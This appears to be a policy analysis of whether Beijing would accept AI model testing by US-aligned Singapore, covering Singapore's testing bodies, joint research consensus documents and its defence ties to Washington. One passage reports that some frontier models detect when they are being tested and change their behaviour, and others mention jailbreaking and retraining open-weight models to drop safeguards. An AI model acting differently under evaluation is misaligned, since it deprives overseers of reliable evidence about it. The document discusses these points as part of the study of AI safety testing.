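# Whether China Would Accept AI Testing by a US-Aligned Singapore

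## What Singapore would be asked to do, and what acceptance means

Singapore's government has spent several years building tools and institutions for testing artificial intelligence (AI). It works closely with the United States on defence and technology, and it also keeps good relations with China. The United States and China make the world's most capable AI models, and neither readily trusts the other's claims about how safe those models are. A country on good terms with both could in principle test models for them. Whether China would accept Singapore in that role depends heavily on which models Singapore would test and on what "accept" means.

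Testing an AI model means giving it prepared tasks and scoring what it does. Developers train a model on data instead of writing its behaviour line by line, so they need to test it afterwards to learn what it can do. When the American developer Anthropic opened its Singapore office in October 2026, its co-founder Ben Mann said of newly trained models that "nobody really knows what exactly the capabilities are", according to Koh (2026), in *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. Some tests measure capability, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Others measure safeguards, which are the limits a developer puts on what the model will do. In red teaming, a common way of testing safeguards, testers act as attackers and try to get the model past its limits.

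Test results depend a good deal on what the testers choose to measure. Singapore and South Korea jointly tested AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, on 12 realistic jobs in areas such as office work and customer service. Agents could finish a job correctly and still mishandle sensitive data, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's page for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A tester who scored only the finished work would have passed them. Two governments can therefore test the same model honestly and reach different conclusions, so a government relying on someone else's results has reason to care who chose the tests.

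What testers can do also depends on their access to the model. With an ordinary user account, they can send it questions and read the answers. If the model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its trained parameters, anyone with enough computing power can run it privately, modify it and attack it for as long as they like. If the developer has not released the model at all, outsiders see only what the developer chooses to show them.

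### The bodies in Singapore and their counterparts

The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) is the Singapore government agency that does most of this work. In 2022 it launched AI Verify, a voluntary framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles such as transparency, robustness and fairness. AI Verify combines technical tests, which run on the model itself, with process checks, for which the company gathers documentary evidence, for example that it assessed the risks or put someone in charge of oversight. At launch, the technical tests covered three of the framework's eight principles, and the process checks covered all eight. The framework now has 11 principles, and IMDA extended it to generative AI in 2025.

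A company that uses AI Verify does the testing itself. It downloads the toolkit and runs it on its own premises, so the model and the data stay there, according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI website. A Chinese company could therefore use AI Verify without showing Singapore anything. But the report it produced would be of limited use to a suspicious foreign government, because it would be the company's account of itself. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information also wrote in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and does not guarantee that a system is safe.

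IMDA also has a not-for-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, which runs AI Verify with company members. The foundation's *About the Foundation* lists creating a "neutral platform" for work on AI testing as one of its aims. Five of the seven "premier members" that set AI Verify's direction in early 2024 were US firms (Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce), according to IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)*. The other two were IMDA itself and the AI company Aicadium.

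The Foundation's work has since moved beyond self-testing. It publishes Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for evaluating large language models, the technology behind chatbots. In May 2026 it announced a programme to accredit private firms that companies can hire to attack their AI products and find weaknesses before release, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board (EDB) in *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026). The Foundation has since accredited a first group, according to its *News* page. These firms are outsiders, but the company whose product they test still picks and pays them.

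Singapore's AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI) comes closest to a state examiner. IMDA sets its policy and represents it to foreign governments, while the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, leads the technical work. The institute evaluates models and leads joint tests with other countries' institutes. It concentrates on how models behave in languages other than English and on the risks of agents. Its *About Us* page names the institutes of Japan, Canada and South Korea as partners. The stated purpose of its testing is to develop tools, understand risks and improve methods, which is some way from ruling on a particular company's model so that a foreign government can act on the ruling.

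IMDA's American counterpart in writing frameworks is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce. NIST publishes a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the two agencies have issued tables, called crosswalks, that match items in AI Verify to items in that framework. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body and the nearest equivalent of the Singapore AISI. The corresponding body in China is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

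### Three jobs Singapore might do

The easiest job would be to test Chinese and American models that are already public and publish the results. Singapore has the tools and staff, and it already runs similar exercises. Its 2026 red teaming challenge had participants from 14 Asia-Pacific countries look for data leaks in AI applications, in English and regional languages. For an open-weight model, Singapore would not need the developer's cooperation.

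Testing unreleased models would be more useful, because the developer could still change or withhold the model in response to the results. It would also address a complaint that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, made at an international meeting on 28 October 2026. He said that what the world knows about the safety of frontier models, the most capable ones, comes from the companies that build them (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026).

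Singapore has been seeking access to such models. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to explore ways to gain access to frontier models for safety and security tests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (2026). The agreement followed alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find unknown software flaws and write attacks that exploit them without human help. In October Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry that provides for technical exchanges on evaluating its models. But Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of policy for the region, said that Singapore gets no priority access to unreleased models, Koh reports. Anthropic has an office in Singapore, and the country's sovereign wealth fund is one of its major backers. If even Anthropic doesn't grant priority access, a Chinese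 developer has no obvious precedent for granting it.

Singapore's hardest job would be to check claims made under an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments have planned a dialogue to share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). Neither task needs a third party to check claims, but a promise about models would. At a Singapore-China forum in September 2026, Singapore minister Tan Kiat How suggested one form such a promise could take, in which countries would agree on when extra safeguards must apply, especially once tests show that a system has crossed an important capability threshold (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

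If Washington and Beijing adopted that rule for models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, someone would have to establish whether a given model had crossed the threshold and whether its safeguards worked. They would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one the company was running. Test questions alone cannot confirm this, since a company could hand over a weaker version. A finding against either side would amount to an accusation that a great power had broken its word, and Singapore's published tests have never had to support such an accusation.

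### Toleration, submission and reliance

"Acceptance" can mean three different things here, and each asks something different of Beijing.

Toleration means China lets Singapore test Chinese models that are already public, without objecting or retaliating. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the parameters of its R1 model in January 2025, and Microsoft offers the model to its cloud customers, as Tao (2026) notes in *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation*, an article in China's state-run *Global Times*. Singapore can test R1 without Beijing's approval, so toleration requires no action from China.

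China could still lose by doing nothing, because a poor report from a respected Asian tester might give other governments a reason to remove DeepSeek products from their systems. The US government ordered its federal civilian agencies to do so shortly before Tao's article appeared in November 2026. But China could not prevent the test and could only punish Singapore afterwards, so Chinese silence about a Singaporean test of R1 would be weak evidence that Beijing trusted Singapore. Beijing might only have decided that the test was not worth a quarrel.

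Submission means that China gives Singapore access to models or information that Singapore could not otherwise test, such as an unreleased successor to R1. China, or a company acting with its consent, would have to choose to give this access, and could easily refuse, even without saying so. Submission also carries a risk that testing R1 does not, because Singapore would learn what the new model can do and where it is weak before China's rivals could find out for themselves. Beijing would have to believe that none of this would reach Washington.

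Reliance means that China bases its own decisions on Singapore's findings about American models. Suppose Anthropic let Singapore examine Claude Mythos Preview, and Singapore reported that the safeguards reliably stopped the model from attacking foreign networks. China would be relying on Singapore if it then put less effort into defending against the model, or accepted that the United States had kept a promise about it. China would not have to reveal any secrets, but its networks could be damaged if the finding was wrong, either because the testers were careless or because Anthropic had shown them a less dangerous version of the model.

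Beijing could tolerate tests of R1 and ignore everything Singapore published about Mythos Preview without contradicting itself. It could also use Singapore's work without relying on it. For example, Chinese officials might cite a Singaporean report that embarrassed an American company simply because it suited them. Better evidence of reliance would be a decision that Beijing made after an unwelcome or reassuring finding and would not have made without it.

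Each job requires different kinds of acceptance. Singapore can test public models if China merely tolerates it, but testing unreleased Chinese models requires China to submit them. To check a US-China agreement, Singapore would need China to submit its own models and rely on the results for American ones, and it would need the equivalent from Washington. Evidence that China would allow the easiest job is therefore weak evidence that it would allow the hardest.

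### A role that no government has proposed

No government appears to have publicly proposed Singapore as a tester between the United States and China. Singapore's own leaders have instead called for international oversight. In September 2026 its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the United Nations that states should consider a UN framework convention on AI safeguards. He also suggested an international institution for AI with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees the peaceful use of nuclear technology (Garekar 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). In October Prime Minister Wong called for an independent global watchdog that could audit AI systems (Zaidi 2026, *PM Wong calls for an independent global body to oversee AI policies*). Under both proposals, an international body would do the work, and Singapore would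 be one member among many.

The United States and China have both approached Singapore about related matters. Washington has said that Singapore can help shape a standard for "trusted AI data centres" (CNA, *US says Singapore can shape standard for 'trusted AI data centres'*, 2026), but that standard concerns the buildings and chips on which models run. China has invited Singapore to take part in its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and Singapore was still considering the invitation in September 2026 (CNA, *Josephine Teo on Singapore's position on global AI cooperation initiatives*, 2026).

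The question is hypothetical because Beijing has had no offer to accept or decline. The only evidence of what it would do is its related conduct, such as how it treats Singapore on other sensitive matters and how it has dealt with foreign scrutiny of Chinese technology.

That conduct could point to any of three responses. Beijing might accept Singapore's tests, because it already does a great deal of business with Singapore and would lose little by allowing them. It might refuse, because it sees Singapore's defence and technology ties to Washington as disqualifying. Or it might bypass Singapore by dealing with the Americans directly and building up its own institutions, such as WAICO.

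Much of the disagreement comes down to four points. The first is what the crosswalks with NIST commit Singapore to. The case for refusal is much stronger if they bind Singapore to American standards than if they are only a convenience for companies. The second is whether a tester has to be neutral to be believed, or whether it is enough that others can check its results. The third is whether Washington would trust tests from a country so open to Chinese firms, since a tester cannot act as a referee if only one side believes it. The fourth is which tests, under which safeguards, could work even if the distrust remains.

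## The case that Beijing would accept Singapore's tests

The argument that Beijing would accept Singapore has four premises:

- China values its relationship with Singapore and would not readily damage it over a test report.
- Chinese AI researchers already work with Singapore on how to test models.
- Singapore does not build frontier models, so it has no product of its own to favour.
- Chinese developers would gain if a credible outsider tested their models.

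If all four hold, China could benefit from Singapore's tests and would have little to fear from them. Singapore's ministers and some of the scientists who attend its meetings have made parts of this argument, but they were usually talking about AI cooperation in general and did not extend it to tests of Chinese models.

### Relations between the two governments

There is plenty of evidence that China values its relationship with Singapore. Since 2013, China has been Singapore's largest goods trading partner and Singapore has been China's largest foreign investor (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore and China advance cooperation at inaugural Singapore China Digital Policy Dialogue*, 2024). In April 2023, President Xi Jinping and Lee Hsien Loong, then Singapore's prime minister, upgraded ties to an "All-Round High-Quality Future-Oriented Partnership" (Tan,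 *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How*, 2024). China has since invited Singapore to join WAICO. Singapore will also chair the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2027, which gives Beijing another reason to stay on good terms.

The partnership's title commits neither side to anything on AI, but Lee's 2023 visit also led to the Digital Policy Dialogue, a series of meetings that does cover AI. Tan co-chairs it with Liu Liehong, the head of China's National Data Administration, and officials, companies and academics attend. At the first meeting, in Beijing in June 2024, one of its two working groups dealt with AI governance. The two sides agreed to promote "mutual learning" among companies and research institutions and to improve their understanding of each other's governance frameworks. The second meeting, in Chongqing in September 2025, was mainly about commercial data transfers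 and the use of AI in logistics and trade. The ministry's summary, *Singapore and China deepen exchange in digital economy* (2025), contains nothing on testing models.

At the third meeting, in Singapore on 22 November 2026, officials from Singapore and China completed a joint mapping of their AI frameworks, according to Lim (2026), in *Chinese Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang meets PM Wong, DPM Gan in S’pore*. Singapore already had crosswalks with NIST, so it now has mappings with both Washington and Beijing. Chinese officials did not treat the American mappings as a reason to refuse, which suggests that technical work with Washington does not by itself disqualify Singapore in Beijing's eyes. However, a mapping only compares frameworks, and officials can complete one without testing a model or revealing a secret.

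Two smaller arrangements from the 2025 meeting look more like testing, because in each, one country relies on the other's documents or checks. In the first, the Singapore Academy of Law and the Shanghai Electronic Certification Authority are piloting a scheme in which each side recognises the other's digital certificates authenticating public documents. The second is TradeTrust, IMDA's system for digital trade documents such as bills of lading. IMDA has completed TradeTrust pilots with several Chinese cities, and AEOTrade, a Beijing-based company, has since extended the system to trade between China and Tanzania.

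Chinese organisations already use an IMDA system in ordinary commerce, and they may soon rely on Singapore to confirm that a document is genuine. But they can usually expose a false certificate by asking the office that supposedly issued it, and the damage is likely to be limited to one transaction. A wrong finding about Claude Mythos Preview would be much harder to detect and could leave Chinese networks open to attack.

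Relations between Chinese and Singaporean leaders were warm in late 2026. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong met Xi in Shenzhen on 20 November. Two days later, China's vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, met Wong in Singapore, and both named AI as an area for closer cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier says China ready to strengthen AI, green development cooperation* (2026). On 23 November, Ding and Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, co-chaired the annual Joint Council for Bilateral Cooperation, the two countries' top forum. Gan told Ding that Singapore wanted to deepen cooperation in AI and other fields, according to Xinhua's *China to expand cooperation with Singapore in technology, digital economy, AI* (2026).

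*Singapore, China reach 29 deals at top bilateral forum* (Lim, 2026) reports that the council concluded 29 agreements, up from 27 in 2025 and 25 in 2024. Those it describes include a renewed memorandum on trade in services and an agreement on public health. None is about testing AI models, even though Josephine Teo, the minister responsible for IMDA, attended. The council would have been a natural place to announce joint testing, so the lack of an announcement suggests that neither government was ready for it, or perhaps that neither had asked for it.

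In The Straits Times' *Singapore and China* (2026), published just before the trip, Wong wrote that countries should "keep their doors open". During the trip, he said that Singapore wanted to stay open to American, Chinese and other foreign technology so that firms could test, use and develop it there (Yew, 2026, *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*). Firms can try out their own products in Singapore without Beijing having to trust the Singapore government's verdict on them. But if Chinese AI products are in everyday use there, tests of those products will look less hostile.

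### What each side says about trust

The foreign ministers of China and Singapore, Wang Yi and Vivian Balakrishnan, met in Beijing on 25 May 2026, and each ministry published an account. In the one from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi Holds Talks with Singaporean Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan* (2026), Wang calls for the two countries to "enhance mutual trust". Balakrishnan replies that they have always had a high level of it, lists AI among the areas for cooperation, and assures Wang that Singapore "will not do anything that goes against or undermines China's interests".

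*Working Visit of Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan to Beijing* (2026), from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is more restrained. It reports that the ministers agreed to strengthen cooperation on the digital economy, but does not mention AI or the assurance about China's interests. Its only reference to mutual trust is a remark that regular exchanges between the two countries help to deepen it.

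China's foreign ministry chose to publish the assurance, so it presumably wants Singapore to keep it. This complicates the case for acceptance, because if Singapore found and published a serious flaw in a Chinese model, Beijing could reasonably say that Singapore had undermined China's interests. When Chinese officials describe trusting Singapore, they seem partly to mean that they expect it to do China no harm. Beijing could therefore accept Singapore as a tester and then stop trusting it after the first bad result.

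### Chinese scientists at Singapore's meetings

The best evidence comes from two scientific meetings. On 26 April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on which problems in AI safety most needed research. The meeting produced a report, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). The organisers called it a "living document" and hoped it would lead to international research collaboration (Singapore Conference on AI). A second meeting, on 18 and 19 May 2026, produced a new edition.

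Chinese researchers helped run both meetings. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing sat on the committee that drafted the 2025 text, and eight of the people named in it were from Tsinghua. No Chinese AI company took part that year, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta sent people. By 2026 several large Chinese companies had joined.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
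| Countries | 11 | 13 |
| Committee members from Chinese institutions | 2 of 8 | 5 of 14 |
| Chinese research bodies whose staff contributed | Tsinghua University, Chinese Academy of Sciences, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Concordia AI | Tsinghua, Fudan and Zhejiang universities, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, Concordia AI |
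| Chinese companies whose staff contributed | None | Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei, RealAI |

Alibaba and ByteDance are the most important additions for testing, because both build large language models that Singapore might want to examine. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology also matters because it is a research institute under China's industry ministry. Oskar Galeev, one of the three lead writers in 2026, works for Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. However, the 2026 list does not include DeepSeek, and it lists no one as belonging to CnAISDA or CAISI, the two bodies that would represent China and the United States on testing.

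Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped to organise both meetings, thinks they revealed an agreement that governments had obscured. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the declaration at an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Tegmark said that Paris "left a misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety" (Davies, 2025, *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash*). He argued that companies could share their safety concerns without their "secret sauce", and that rival governments had no interest in disasters in each other's countries. Xue called the 2025 report "a promising sign" at a time of geopolitical fragmentation.

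### What the scientists agreed about testing

The 2025 contributors supported outside testing. They wanted researchers to build systems that would let an outsider examine a model thoroughly while protecting the developer's intellectual property. Ideally the test would be double-blind: the tester could not copy the model's parameters because they would have no direct access to them, and the developer could not prepare the model for the tests because they would not know exactly which ones the tester was running.

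A double-blind test would reduce China's risk in submitting an unreleased model, because Singapore would never hold a copy that could reach Washington. The tester would still learn what the model could do, so some risk would remain. The contributors also said that nobody had settled how much access each kind of test requires, and that much of the engineering remained to be done.

Song and colleagues also argued that competitors have a common interest in some safety work, much as Boeing and Airbus compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. For example, they thought companies and countries might want to agree on risk thresholds or warn each other if a new system could help criminals around the world. But they said techniques that draw out a model's more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

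That exception covers much of what Singapore would have to do. To find out whether a model can carry out a serious cyberattack, a tester has to try to make it do so in a controlled setting, and the techniques that work best are also useful to attackers. Tegmark's point about the secret sauce is therefore persuasive for research priorities but much less so for tests of an unreleased model, because the developer or its government may want to hide the dangerous capability itself.

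The 2026 edition went further on testing, and added a companion report on AI agents and a new section on how societies can cope when safeguards fail. According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute, the edition reported that academics now broadly agree that testers can scrutinise a model better with deeper access to it and to the company behind it. It recommended that open-weight models be tested for worst-case misuse before release, including by deliberately retraining them to do harm. It also discussed chips that could prove to another country what was running on them without exposing company secrets. Such chips might one day help to check an international agreement.

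The contributors also acknowledged that testing has limits. Some frontier models can now detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Apollo Research concluded that its tests of one Anthropic model could not provide reliable evidence of how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions, because its output so often included remarks that it was being tested. This makes it harder to expect China to rely on Singapore's tests, since even if Beijing trusted Singapore completely, it could still doubt a reassuring result about an American model.

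### What attendance proves

Attending a conference is very different from submitting a model for testing. The Alibaba researcher who contributed in 2026 did not have to bring an unreleased model to Singapore, and agreeing that outside testing deserves research does not oblige anyone to undergo it. Both editions contain a notice that the contributors' views are their own and not necessarily their employers', and the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes the 2026 edition as a scientific consensus and "not a policy document".

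Despite the notice, the attendance is fairly good evidence that Beijing is content for its experts to discuss testing in Singapore. Staff of a ministry's research institute and of companies like Huawei would probably not put their names and employers on a document organised by a foreign government if Beijing objected to the exercise. And their numbers grew between the two meetings, which would be odd if the first had caused trouble at home. Beijing is also more likely to tolerate the tests themselves, since it would look inconsistent if it let its experts help Singapore improve its testing methods and then punished Singapore for using them on a public model such as DeepSeek's R1.

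Chinese participants have also done some testing in Singapore's programmes, which adds practical work to the evidence from the conferences. Singapore ran a regional red teaming challenge to see how advanced models handled the region's languages and values. *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article by IMDA officials on the OECD's AI website, lists China among the countries that took part, along with India, Japan, South Korea and several Southeast Asian states.

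However, the Chinese participants were there as testers. The officials do not say that any Chinese model was tested, and it is much easier to help attack someone else's model than to submit your own. It is also unclear whether China took part again in 2026, because the Singapore AI Safety Institute's summary of that year's challenge does not name the participating countries.

### A tester with no frontier model of its own

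Singapore does not compete with OpenAI or DeepSeek to build the most capable models, and its government does not seem to want to. Lee reports that Tan told the Singapore-China forum in September 2026 that the country should become "exceptionally good" at turning AI into economic and social value instead of accumulating AI capacity. Tan compared this with Singapore's role as a financial centre, which he said had succeeded because companies and investors from different parts of the world can operate there with confidence.

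Tan was talking about business, but the comparison could extend to testing. A financial centre attracts rivals because they expect it to apply the same rules to all of them. In a small example from AI, Ant International, a payments company that grew out of China's Ant Group, is working with Mastercard and Visa on common ways to identify AI agents that make purchases. Singapore's central bank is working with all three. Chinese-founded and American companies are thus willing to settle a technical question about AI together, with a Singapore regulator involved.

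Singapore has no frontier model of its own, which removes one possible bias. If it sold a competitor to DeepSeek's models, every bad result for DeepSeek would look self-serving. But Singapore's sovereign wealth fund has backed Anthropic, so the state stands to gain if Anthropic's models do better than Chinese ones. A suspicious official in Beijing could use that investment to argue that the tests are biased.

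Singapore's lack of a rival model also does little to persuade China to submit its models for testing. That decision depends mostly on whether Singapore would keep China's secrets, and a tester with nothing to sell could still leak what it learned, deliberately or because it was hacked.

### What Chinese developers would gain

Chinese developers have a commercial reason to want outside tests. After the US government told its civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, buyers in other countries had reason to wonder whether to do the same. A developer's own assurances will not settle that question, and the Chinese government's may not either. The 2026 contributors wrote that independent testing can check developers' claims, help buyers decide and increase public trust.

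A good report from Singapore could be especially valuable in Southeast Asia. Singapore has chaired ASEAN's working group on AI governance and led work on the association's guides to using AI responsibly, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Neighbouring countries' government departments and banks that cannot test models themselves might well trust Singapore's results. Singapore's work on regional languages would also help, because these customers need it and American or European testers are likely to neglect it.

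The benefit depends on passing, though, and developers that publish their models' parameters would start at a disadvantage. The 2026 contributors estimated that the best open-weight models were between three and 12 months behind the best closed ones, but they were much less positive about safeguards. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can filter what users ask and what the model answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out such filters and retrain the model to ignore its built-in limits. A report on what R1 can do might therefore be flattering, but a report on how well it resists misuse would probably be damaging.

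DeepSeek would prefer the first kind of test. But tests that the developer does not control would do the most to convince a wary buyer, and they are also the most likely to embarrass the developer.

Beijing's interests also differ from those of the companies. Alibaba might decide that sales in Indonesia were worth the risk of letting Singapore examine an unreleased model. Chinese officials would see little of the revenue and would have to consider what a foreign government might learn about the country's most advanced technology. The two interests are closer for models that are already public, because Washington could learn anything a test reveals by downloading the model itself. The commercial argument is therefore a decent reason to expect Beijing to tolerate tests of released models, and perhaps to expect some help from developers, but a weak reason to expect China to submit unreleased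 ones.

### Whether joint work leads to a formal role

People who favour Singapore's approach could accept most of these objections but reply that they are premature. On this view, governments do not give a sensitive job to an institution they have never worked with. Officials and scientists first get to know how the other side behaves through conferences, mappings and shared exercises, and a formal role may follow. IMDA officials made a similar argument when they described the 2025 Consensus as the beginning of a broader dialogue. Tan has likewise said that countries should build common ground around "a few practical things" and keep channels of communication open even when competition is intense.

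Recent history gives this reply some support. The Digital Policy Dialogue promised mutual learning in 2024 and had a finished mapping in 2026. The number of Chinese AI companies at Singapore's scientific meetings rose from zero to five within 13 months. Staff from Huawei and OpenAI have also contributed to the same Singapore report on AI safety, which many people would have thought unlikely in early 2025.

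But none of these steps required much of China. Beijing gave up no secrets by comparing frameworks or letting researchers attend a conference, and it could have stopped at any time. A government that never intended to submit a model would have had just as much reason to take part, since its experts would learn what foreign testers look for and have a say in the methods. So the record fits the theory that trust is growing, but it fits almost as well with the theory that China will take part as long as it has to give up little.

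A joint test would help tell the two apart. The Singapore AISI already runs such tests with other countries' institutes, but it names no Chinese body among its partners. Shanghai AI Laboratory is an obvious candidate because its researchers contributed to both editions of the Consensus. The institute and the laboratory could start with a Chinese model that is already public, agree on the tests in advance and publish the results whatever they were. China would then risk a bad result that it had helped produce and could not easily dismiss, which is more than it has risked in Singapore so far.

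## The case that Beijing would refuse because of Singapore's ties to Washington

In a joint test with Shanghai AI Laboratory, Chinese researchers would work with the government of an American security partner. US warships and patrol aircraft operate from Singapore, Singapore's air force is buying American F-35 fighters, and in December 2025 the country joined Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on AI supply chains. If Beijing refuses Singapore's tests, these ties are the most likely reason.

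The case for refusal rests on Singapore's reliance on the United States for weapons, training and a military presence in the region, which it could not easily replace. Even if Singapore does not take orders from Washington, it would have a lot to lose by refusing if American officials asked what it had learned from an unreleased Chinese model. Chinese officials would probably never find out whether anyone had asked, or what Singapore had answered. A cautious government in China's position would keep its unreleased models at home, and would give up little by doing so, because it could still trade with Singapore and send scientists to conferences there.

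### The defence agreements

In November 1990, Singapore's first prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, and the US vice-president, Dan Quayle, signed a memorandum that lets US forces use Singapore's military facilities for transit and logistics. The two governments added Changi Naval Base in 1998, according to *2019 Protocol of Amendment to the 1990 Memorandum of Understanding* (2019), a fact sheet from Singapore's Ministry of Defence. The Congressional Research Service notes in *U.S.-Singapore Relations* (2026) that Changi is one of the few facilities in the world that can take a US aircraft carrier.

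The 1990 memorandum covered ships and aircraft, but the Strategic Framework Agreement of July 2005 also covered technology. In it, the United States recognised Singapore as a "Major Security Cooperation Partner". Under the framework, the two governments extended the 1990 memorandum by 15 years and signed a Defence Cooperation Agreement. That agreement set up an annual dialogue between senior defence officials, supported joint research projects and provided for "enhanced sharing of defence technology", according to the ministry's fact sheet *The Strategic Framework Agreement* (2005).

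In December 2015 Singapore and the United States enhanced their Defence Cooperation Agreement. They named technology as one of five areas for closer work and added new fields, including cyber defence and biosecurity (Singapore's Ministry of Defence, *Singapore, US Step Up Defence Cooperation*, 2015). Those two fields overlap with the main questions in testing frontier AI models, such as whether a model can help someone attack a network or make a biological weapon.

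In September 2019, Lee Hsien Loong and Donald Trump extended the 1990 memorandum by 15 years. US forces can use Singapore's air and naval bases until 2035, according to the South China Morning Post in *Singapore renews military bases pact with US*. Fang wrote in *Singapore's balancing act in building defence ties* that the renewal kept the old terms, which may have disappointed observers who expected new areas of cooperation.

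Three cybersecurity memorandums from August 2021 matter more for AI testing than the renewal does. One is between the two defence ministries and covers information sharing, the exchange of threat indicators (technical signs of an attack) and combined training. Another links the two countries' civilian cybersecurity agencies, and the third covers threats to financial markets (The White House, *Strengthening the U.S.-Singapore Strategic Partnership*, 2021). In 2023 the governments added an annual dialogue on critical and emerging technology, which covers AI and defence innovation.

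If Singapore tested an unreleased Chinese model and found that it could break into a widely used kind of server, the finding would also be information about a cyber threat, which Singapore has agreed in general terms to share with the United States. The White House's summary of the memorandums does not mention AI models. Singapore could promise China that it would keep test results separate, but Beijing would have to take that promise on trust.

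Arms purchases also tie Singapore to Washington. In January 2020 the US State Department approved the possible sale of up to 12 F-35B fighters for an estimated $2.75 billion (Defense Security Cooperation Agency, *Singapore*, 2020). In 2024 Singapore announced plans to buy eight more F-35s. In January 2026 the State Department approved the possible sale of P-8A maritime patrol aircraft and lightweight torpedoes for an estimated $2.316 billion, according to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency. US P-8s stationed in Singapore already patrol the South China Sea, most of which China claims.

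These weapons give Washington leverage behind any request it makes to Singapore about a Chinese model, even though they have nothing to do with testing AI. To fly the F-35, its most advanced aircraft, Singapore will need American parts, software and training for decades. More than 1,000 Singaporean military personnel are also assigned to bases in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service.

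### Why Singapore is not a treaty ally

Singapore is still not a US treaty ally. The United States has treaties with Japan and the Philippines that commit it to help defend them. Singapore's agreements provide for access, training and technology but contain no such commitment. The Congressional Research Service describes the American approach as "places-not-bases", meaning that US forces mostly rotate through facilities that belong to Singapore, which avoids awkward questions of sovereignty.

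The arrangement suits Singapore, which wants American forces nearby but does not want to join a camp against China, its largest trading partner. Singapore has praised greater US engagement in Asia but warned that trying to "contain" China would backfire. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated this general position in Beijing on 21 November 2026, saying that Singapore simply wanted to "stay friends" and do business with both countries (Low, 2026, *Singapore can 'make a good living' in a multipolar world*). He had met Trump and Xi that week and said both understood where Singapore stood.

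Wong also suggested that this openness has limits. Yew reports that he hoped countries would stay free to use both American and Chinese technology in most sectors, but said some split might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas. His example of technology that could stay open was self-driving cars, which Singapore is trying out from Chinese companies and will soon take from an American one. Unreleased frontier models are much closer to the sensitive, high-end technology he described than to self-driving cars.

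The lack of an alliance treaty matters much less to a Chinese official deciding whether to hand over a model than it would in a war over Taiwan, where the United States could not invoke one to bring Singapore in. Countries can share intelligence without being allies, and *Strategic Defense Cooperation* (Truong, 2025) lists intelligence sharing as part of the US-Singapore partnership.

### Pax Silica

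Most of the defence agreements predate today's AI models, but Pax Silica is about AI. The United States launched it at a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. The United States, Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Singapore signed its founding declaration.

Singapore has signed the US-led Pax Silica Declaration. The signatories agreed to encourage partnerships across the technology supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres and "frontier foundation models", and said they wanted to build an "economic security order" (Ng, 2025, *Singapore signs US-led Pax Silica Declaration on AI, global tech supply chain*). The declaration is non-binding, so it cannot oblige Singapore to give Washington test results. But it puts Singapore in a US-led group with an interest in the kind of model it would be testing for China.

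Singapore was the only South-East Asian country among the first signatories of Pax Silica. Ruben Durante, an economist at the National University of Singapore, called it "precisely the kind of 'trusted node'" that Washington wanted, citing its governance, capital markets and data centres (Ang, *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica*, 2025). Singapore also makes around 10% of the world's chips. Anant Shivraj of Boston Consulting Group said other countries in the region were building up their AI industries but still lacked infrastructure and had their talent spread thin.

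Singapore's government played down the political side of its involvement in the Pax Silica summit. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked what Singapore was contributing, which companies were involved and how the government would measure success. The digital ministry's reply named no contributions, companies or targets. It described the summit as a discussion of opportunities in areas such as advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and said that taking part was in line with Singapore's policy of cooperating with international partners "on the basis of mutual benefit" (Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *MDDI's response to PQ on Singapore's Involvement in the Pax Silica Summit*, 2026).

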